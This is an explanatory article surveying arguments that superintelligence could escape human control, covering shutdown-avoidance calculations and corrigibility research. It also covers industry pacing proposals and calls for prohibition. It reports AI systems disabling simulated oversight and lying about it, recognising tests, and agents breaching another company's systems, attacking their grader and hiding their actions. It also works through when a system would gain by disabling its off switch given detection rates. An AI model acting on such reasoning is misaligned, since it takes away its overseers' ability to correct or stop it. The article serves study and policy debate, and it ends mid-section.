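# Whether superintelligence could escape human control, and the case for mandatory safety standards

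## What the claim says and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The claim is that an AI system that improves faster than people can oversee it could escape human control unless security mechanisms are in place first. Some people conclude that the law should require these mechanisms before developers build such systems.

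Set out in full, the argument is a chain:

1. AI systems reach abilities well beyond those of the best humans.
2. Those abilities grow faster than people's means of overseeing them.
3. The safeguards that should make up the difference are missing, or they fail.
4. People can then no longer correct or stop the systems.
5. Safeguards should therefore come first, and the law should make them compulsory.

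A reader can doubt any one link and accept the others. They may expect superhuman AI but think it will arrive slowly enough for oversight to keep up, or expect it soon but trust the safeguards. The last link is a recommendation, while the others are predictions, so it also needs premises about what laws can achieve. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in a preprint, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. They write the second link as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, restrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. It does show that a widening gap need not mean failure, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The first link may also be stronger than the argument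 needs, because weaker systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in only one field, so neither is a superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The paper places artificial general intelligence (AGI) far lower, at roughly the level of the median human on most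 cognitive tasks. Even a superintelligence that met the stricter definition would face limits from physics and the theory of computation, so the claim does not depend on an all-powerful machine.

Control is people's ability to know what an AI system is doing and to correct, limit and stop it. Oversight is the part of control that involves checking a system's work and conduct well enough to find and correct faults. A security mechanism is any technical or organisational measure that limits, monitors or stops an AI system regardless of the system's aims, such as a sealed computer network or a rule that two employees must approve an action.

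Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend. A system's aims are the results its behaviour tends towards, and the term does not imply consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a simple example of misalignment. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Fetch the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from good training results which of the two the agent had learned.

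A system can be aligned and still uncontrolled. Suppose a company hands its computer network to a system that does exactly what the company wants, but works too fast for any employee to follow and cannot be shut down. Things go well as long as the company's wishes stay the same and its trust is justified. If either changes, nobody can intervene. A misaligned system, meaning one with the wrong aims, can also be under control, for example if it runs inside a sealed network where staff check every output before anyone uses it.

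Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, accept only the second half of this. In their view, a system that robustly pursues its developers' intentions will remain controllable, so alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. This requires alignment to be robust, and developers who cannot check a system's conduct cannot tell whether its alignment will hold in a new situation. On the definition of control used above, those developers have already lost some control. Uuk and colleagues also caution that, for the misaligned system in its sealed network, whether safety measures suffice depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for very capable systems.

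Control also covers more than literal obedience. Uuk and colleagues use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It starts with a system that follows orders to the letter, then moves to one that applies common sense, one that infers what people want, and finally one that acts on what it believes they would approve of, without waiting for a command. Literal obedience is dangerous when an order is badly worded. Each step away from it makes the system more useful but harder to predict, so developers who want protection from their own careless instructions have to give up some control.

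### Sudden and gradual loss of control

People could lose control of AI systems in two ways. In a sudden loss, the systems evade their operators by concealing what they are doing, disabling monitoring, copying themselves to other machines or resisting shutdown. In a gradual loss, people hand over decisions one after another, because the systems seem reliable and competitors are doing the same, until they cannot take the decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the first kind "active" and the second "passive", which describes how control is lost without implying how quickly. A system might evade its operators over years.

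The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats a gradual loss of control as more likely, with models gaining influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. There is some evidence for the first stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower about three months after they began working with AI support. These are small effects on individuals, and people can relearn a skill. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when no realistic means of restoring human influence remain, and neither study comes close to showing that.

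Sudden and gradual loss of control call for different safeguards. A sealed network does not protect against gradual loss, which can happen even when systems work as intended and never resist anyone. Most of the technical literature, including the *International AI Safety Report*'s chapter on the subject, focuses on sudden loss.

Definitions of loss of control also vary in breadth. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, defines it as any situation in which oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, distinguishes three degrees: deviation, where the harm is slight and easy to interrupt; bounded loss of control, where the harm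 is severe but people can still end it; and strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and people cannot readily end it. Whether loss of control has already occurred depends on the definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. This arguably met RAND's definition, but it was not strict loss of control, because people regained command of the agents.

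### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry that machines could escape human control is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing raised it in a 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it a form that is still useful in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His example was a checkers (draughts) program that learned from its own record and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

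Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine that is no more intelligent than they are if it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing. To intervene, they need both the power to change the machine's course and the information that tells them to use it, but "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that human understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance. The demand that safeguards come first is a stricter version of that condition.

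The statistician I. J. Good added self-improvement in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and makes explicit the repetition on which it relies. The argument runs as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
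3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. A better machine is also a better designer, so the first can build a second, the second a third, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute once the definition is granted. The explosion is easier to dispute, although Good thought it beyond question. Machines could keep improving on their predecessors without causing an explosion. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Ord therefore counts a process as self-improvement even when the gains soon fizzle out.

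Good's steps also concern intelligence, so a further argument is needed to connect them with control. Ord offers several. Self-improvement would probably speed up the growth of AI capabilities more than it would speed up safety research or public deliberation. Larger jumps between models would prevent society from learning from the faults of intermediate ones, and a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems might speed up safety research as well, though they regard the danger as severe.

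In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential explanation of why a more intelligent machine might resist correction, called the instrumental convergence thesis. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger to a wide readership. As Uuk and colleagues summarise the thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system that someone has switched off cannot complete its task, so a system built to complete tasks has a reason to stay on, whatever the task is. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources, and neither behaviour requires hostility. A mathematical result from 2021 lends some support by showing that, for most reward functions (the formulas that score an agent's behaviour in training), the best strategy keeps a wide range of options available. But the proof concerns agents that follow the best possible strategy, which trained systems do only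 approximately. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, whether a real system behaves this way depends on its objective and the constraints around it.

### The assessment of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, names three conditions for loss of control. Systems must have sufficient capabilities, especially the ability to hide their conduct from oversight, carry out long plans and defeat attempts to regain control. They must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, either because they are misaligned or because someone directs them to. And people must deploy them with the access and permissions to do damage. For example, an agent with its own cloud computing account has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

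On the first condition, the *International AI Safety Report* found that systems in early 2026 showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Models regularly recognised that they were being tested, which makes test results harder to trust. But agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, a key step in copying themselves elsewhere. Experts disagreed widely about future systems. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others expected that AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also found that it is difficult to say when a model becomes dangerous enough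 to warrant mandatory safeguards, which bears on the last step of the argument.

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control would require, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the team independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole of it and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six properties "weakly plausible" and none higher. The label means that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, and is not an estimate of probability. Autonomous replication was "speculative" because its two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible", which seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that models recognise tests. The discrepancy arises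 partly because tests cannot easily distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text, and because the rating changes with the strictness of the scoring.

Both assessments are dated, and neither can establish how later systems behave. Uuk and colleagues examined models released up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report* came out before the Hugging Face breach, in which some of the behaviour it had described in laboratories occurred outside them.

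### What the strongest systems can and cannot do

By late 2026 the best AI systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, according to Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. AI systems also write most of the code at the companies that build them. Genewein and colleagues list achievements in other fields, several of them known mainly from the developers' own publications: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Some of this work is still very expensive. Systems of this generation also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and they cannot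 complete some tasks at all. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. These systems exceed human ability in many respects, but their abilities are too uneven to amount to superintelligence.

### Three views of the claim

There are three broad positions. Some argue that people can keep control if developers raise the limits on capability only as fast as they can prove the safeguards, so the place to act is the third link of the chain. Others argue that no available safeguard would work against a superintelligence, so governments should prohibit anyone from building one. Still others expect AI to stay controllable by ordinary means, such as sound engineering, existing institutions and the gradual correction of faults, because its abilities will grow or spread too slowly, or matter too little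 on their own, for the chain to be completed.

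## The view that control is possible if capability limits rise only with proven safeguards

The best-known defenders of this view run companies that build the most capable AI systems. They expect superintelligence and want its benefits, and they think people can stay in control of it if developers hold capability back until they can show that their safeguards work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, states the view most directly. Altman and Brockman believe that AI should empower people and leave them in charge of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

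### A ceiling and a series of thresholds

The essay proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. This ceiling could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people's own abilities grow. The second is a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place.

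NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman says he expects the difficulty of monitoring and aligning models to limit progress in the near term. Soon afterwards, he thinks, the public will have to decide how far beyond human intelligence it wants AI to go. A developer can meet a safety threshold by producing evidence, but a ceiling on capability also requires that public decision.

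OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives a reason for developers to prove their safeguards in advance rather than repair faults as they find them, as engineers in many other fields do. OpenAI tracks its models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation; GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning; and a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests, which would make audits less reliable as the stakes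 rise.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He concedes that perplexity has weaknesses as a shared measure.

The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the two principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". A movable limit can still bind if the people it restrains cannot move it whenever they like. A bridge's weight limit, for example, is real even if the authorities intend to raise it once engineers have strengthened the bridge. But that limit is a specific number backed by an authority. Pachocki asks the industry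 to settle on a first limit without suggesting a figure, and Altman calls the ceiling "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, so Downes has a point until someone supplies those details.

### Why a loyal system might still be beyond control

Thresholds alone would be enough if good alignment guaranteed control. Altman and Brockman deny that it does. As Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them, even if developers manage to build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

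1. To control a system, people must be able to tell what it is doing and judge whether it should continue.
2. A system far more intelligent than people may act on plans that nobody can follow, even when it explains them.
3. People would then have no sound basis for deciding when to intervene.
4. Alignment settles what the system aims at, but does not make its conduct easier to understand.
5. A perfectly aligned system may therefore be beyond control, so alignment is no substitute for a limit on how far AI surpasses people.

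The second step is the least certain, because people often check work they could not have done themselves. A mathematician may follow a proof she would never have found, and a patient can tell that a treatment has worked without understanding the chemistry. The argument applies only to a system whose work people cannot check even in this way, and nobody knows how far beyond human ability such a system would have to be.

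Another objection to the last step is that a system that truly wanted what people want would presumably want them to stay in charge. It would explain itself honestly and accept a shutdown order, which is why Uuk and colleagues hold that robust alignment is sufficient for control. One answer is Wiener's point that people need information to know when to press the off switch. If a system were vastly beyond their understanding, most of that information would come from the system itself. Even if it were honest, people would have to take its honesty on trust. The disagreement is therefore partly about what control means. Altman and Brockman's conclusion follows if control requires independent human judgement, but it need not follow if reliable obedience is enough.

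Their argument also weakens their first principle, which would let the capability ceiling rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases. If even perfect alignment leaves a system beyond control, better alignment cannot by itself justify raising the ceiling. That would take better ways of seeing what a system is doing, or people who can understand more.

### What people would lose

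Suppose that a system escapes human control, but its goals happen to match people's exactly. If the match were certain to last, people might lose very little in health or wealth, and a capability limit would do harm by delaying the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

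Nobody can be certain of a system's aims, however. If developers misjudge a system they can still correct, the damage is limited to what happens before they correct it, whereas the damage from one they cannot correct may never end. This is the strongest reason to want control over a system that seems loyal. It does not depend on human self-government having any special value, but it weakens as the evidence of alignment improves.

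People may also disagree about whose wishes "what people want" refers to. A system that serves its owner counts as aligned in the usual sense, yet everyone else may have no control over it. In posts from September 2026, quoted in The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, Altman warned of this danger as well as of losing the future to AI. He said one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful system to impose a worldview on everyone else. Promising that AI will be loyal without specifying whom it will be loyal to makes this danger worse.

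OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* describes a loss that could occur even if AI systems treat people well. It is adapted from a lecture by Dean Ball, who works at the company but gives his own views. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can, even people who use AI themselves. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose their leading place in commerce, and later perhaps in politics. Ball allows that they might "benefit tremendously" if the machines held them in high regard, but they would still depend on the machines' goodwill. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one values self-government for its own sake or only for its results, and no evidence about AI can settle that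 question.

Ball's example also shows a gap in the proposed ceiling. The systems in his company only have to be good enough that human involvement is a hindrance, which could happen long before they are vastly beyond human understanding. A ceiling set well above human ability might prevent people from suddenly losing control to an incomprehensible machine without stopping them from gradually handing control over.

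### Amodei's slower pace

Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's September essay focuses on how quickly it improves: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wants developers to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he does not want training to stop.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had, he writes, been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could, within 6 to 12 months, take over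 much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's forecast, and he does not claim that the breach came close to that outcome.

Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he has in mind for the time, including more careful operations, longer testing, and research into what happens inside models.

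His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the AI testing group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
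2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The rest of the plan depends most on the evaluators, because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but finds that they do not give them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

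Coordination between companies raises legal problems, since competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei says that some of the most useful agreements will need government support. Coordination between governments is harder still. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. He also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". There has been some progress since then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

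This second essay came out on the same day as Altman and Brockman's. It outlines a law that would require five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic also announced its own speed limit. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow over time. The current delay is mostly symbolic, because it would lengthen a four-month cycle between model generations by at most about 12%.

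### Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, added his own warning in a November 2026 post quoted by Common Dreams. He wrote that superintelligence was arriving, and that people could lose control of unconstrained self-improvement or of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He rejected any "handover" of society to AI. He argued that a future in which everyone has more agency is possible, but probably requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path".

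Wang goes further than Altman and Amodei in asking the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable, but he is much vaguer about what anyone should do. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang does not say that Meta will slow down or that the government should make it do so. The post is evidence that concern has spread to another leading developer, but it adds no mechanism to the other proposals.

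### What has changed since 2023

Altman and Brockman had proposed limits before. In May 2023 they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published "Governance of superintelligence", which The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) analysed that week. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and thought it was a good time to start considering how to govern it. They suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also raised the possibility of capping yearly growth in frontier capability, though Amodei later judged that slowing down that year would have achieved little.

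In 2023 the threshold marked the point at which inspection would begin, whereas in 2026 it marks the point at which progress must wait until a developer has demonstrated its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes the 2023 proposal's warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". The danger was also more immediate by 2026. The earlier proposal concerned systems that did not yet exist, but OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company by the time of the later one.

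Altman now puts less weight on waiting for governments. In his September posts, he welcomed federal safety rules but said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they begin. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he considered state support most necessary for international coordination. The 2023 proposal called for the public to set the outer limits of AI systems democratically, and Altman still holds a similar view, leaving it to society to decide how far AI should surpass people. Neither the proposal nor his current position has produced a procedure for making that decision.

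### Level, speed and inspection

The proposals overlap, and Altman has endorsed both a ceiling and a slower pace, but they guard against different failures. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between capability and control. A ceiling is meant to keep that gap below some maximum, while a slower pace makes it grow less quickly and gives safety research a chance to close it. If that research stalls, a slower pace only postpones the moment when AI becomes uncontrollable, while a ceiling would hold. But a ceiling lets developers race until they reach it, and it gives no protection if they have set it too high, which is a serious possibility because nobody can say in advance which abilities appear at which level.

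Outside evaluators embedded in a company can discover that it has crossed a threshold early or skipped a waiting period, but they cannot make it stop. Without inspection, though, each company would have to take its rivals' word for their restraint. The view is strongest when it combines inspection with a slower pace to gain time and a ceiling in case that time is not enough.

### Can the people running the race be trusted to slow it?

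Altman, Amodei and Wang all help to run companies that are racing to build the systems they warn about, and some critics doubt their sincerity. A warning about a product's power can also advertise it, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing when Amodei's first essay appeared. But self-interested people can still be right about a danger. The Algorithmic Bridge also points out that Altman wrote about why people should fear and regulate superintelligence in February 2015, before he founded OpenAI.

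Mowshowitz makes a more damaging objection, which holds even if everyone is sincere. Amodei defends Anthropic's existence by describing a "Race to the Top", in which a company that builds carefully and still succeeds shows others that they can do the same, and pushes them to copy it. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best available practices are inadequate, as he believes, then spreading them does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

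The companies mainly answer that no single firm can fix this. They argue that a developer that stops alone loses its influence and leaves the work to less careful rivals or, in Amodei's version, to authoritarian states. OpenAI's essay says the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Shared rules would remove the disadvantage of being cautious. A company can therefore compete to build more capable systems and sincerely ask for limits on everyone, much as a fishing crew may overfish and vote for quotas. An insincere company could make the same argument, so a better test is what a company gives up before its rivals do. So far, companies have made a few pauses that put them at a disadvantage, given evaluators some access and waited two weeks.

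Both companies also promise to stop if necessary. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. A company that is preparing a stock market listing and has rivals close behind has strong reasons not to discover such a mistake. Amodei partly concedes this in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

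## The view that no available safeguard would hold, so superintelligence should be prohibited

People who want to prohibit superintelligence mostly agree with Altman and Amodei about the danger, but they think the proposed remedies would fail. A rising ceiling and a slower pace both depend on developers eventually having safeguards good enough to let them continue. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts laws against superintelligence and lobbies for them in Britain and the United States.

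Much of the reasoning comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out its position in five steps:

1. AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence would very probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
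5. Governments can still prevent the catastrophe if they act aggressively enough.

MIRI concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares defend the third step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their account, developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses the goals that result. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People now make sweeteners that provide the taste without the energy. The agent that ran to the coin's old position made the same kind of error on a small scale. A superintelligence could cause extinction without hating anyone if its goals left people out and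 it had a use for the land, energy and materials that keep them alive.

The argument of the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, depends less on a superintelligence having bad goals. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he writes that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that a superintelligence would be too fast and too complex to control in this way, even if its goals were good. Altman and Brockman say nearly the same about perfect alignment, but Aguirre concludes that nobody should build the system. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he proposes legal caps on the computation used to train a model, at 10^27 operations, and on the speed at which it runs. Developers could still build powerful tools, as long as they did not combine high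 autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that a system has a reason to stay switched on, whatever its task. Suppose a system gets 10 points for achieving its goal and nothing if its operators shut it down first, which has a 20% chance of happening. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 8 points. If it loses 1 point by disabling the switch, it still scores 9, so it does better by disabling it.

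- Complying is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Preventing shutdown is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

A system that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable its off switch whenever the value of its goal, multiplied by the chance of shutdown, exceeds the score it loses by disabling the switch. The goal could be curing a disease or counting paper clips, since only its value enters the calculation.

Safeguards can change the result. If staff catch 15% of attempts and shut the system down each time, an attempt is worth only 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5, and complying is better. In this example, any detection rate above 10% is enough. MIRI worries that a superintelligence would find ways to disable the switch with little effort and little chance of being caught.

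Another possible fix is to reward the system for accepting shutdown. If shutdown also earned 10 points, the system would get 10 for complying and 9 for preventing it. But if disabling the switch loses the system almost no points, any reward below 10 still gives it a reason to resist, and any reward above 10 gives it a reason to provoke its own shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied designs that balance the two outcomes exactly. They found that such a system has no reason to resist shutdown but also no reason to keep the switch working, for instance in other systems it builds.

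Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) offered a different answer in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot does not have a fixed goal of its own. It tries to do what a person wants, but is unsure what that is. Say it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
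- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the action, and letting the person switch it off if the action is bad, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 points by letting the person control the switch, because it learns from the person's decision. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action and the person always chooses correctly, the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], because the person blocks every bad action. This is never less than the expected value of acting at once, E[U], or of switching off, 0.

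But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 40%, the robot's own chance of being wrong. Similarly, a robot that is 95% sure gains from waiting only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to someone more reliable than itself, and a superintelligence might seldom meet such a person.

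Ryan Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that if programmers build in mistaken assumptions about what people value, the robot can become confident of the wrong answer and ignore a shutdown command. The off-switch game refutes the idea that every intelligent machine must resist correction, but it does not supply a working safeguard, because leading developers do not build their models this way and nobody has shown how to keep a large model uncertain about human wishes as it becomes more capable.

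### Only one attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method is unavailable for superintelligence, because developers can practice only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, while the safeguard has to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If it fails, nobody will be able to try again. They compare the problem to space probes, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot repair after launch. NASA lost contact with one such probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit.

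In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get the critical case right on the first attempt, but rejects the idea that they can learn little from earlier attempts. Weaker systems can deceive, cheat and evade monitoring in ways that researchers can study and try to correct. In the breach at Hugging Face, for example, the agents coordinated and concealed what they were doing.

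The shutdown calculation gives a reason to doubt that those lessons carry over to stronger systems. The system that staff catch 15% of the time complies. If it becomes more capable and they catch it only 5% of the time, resisting is worth 8.5, more than the 8 it gets from complying, so it resists even though its goal has not changed. We would therefore expect a good record among weak systems whether they are well aligned or badly aligned with no prospect of success. Researchers can partly address this by giving a system a false opportunity to misbehave, but that works only while the system cannot recognise the test.

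People also have to act on the warnings. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew the safeguards, and says that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. OpenAI's pause later that month suggests that incidents have some effect. Miotti (2026) does not think anyone should rely on this, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

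The one-attempt argument is strongest if AI goes quickly from being too weak to threaten anyone to being too strong to stop. How quickly this happens depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If the change takes decades and involves many systems of similar strength, there may be no single critical attempt.

### A theorem about containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, bases its proof on the halting problem. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can examine every other program, together with its input, and always report correctly whether it will finish or run for ever. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that consults the tester about itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester would be wrong about that program.

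Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

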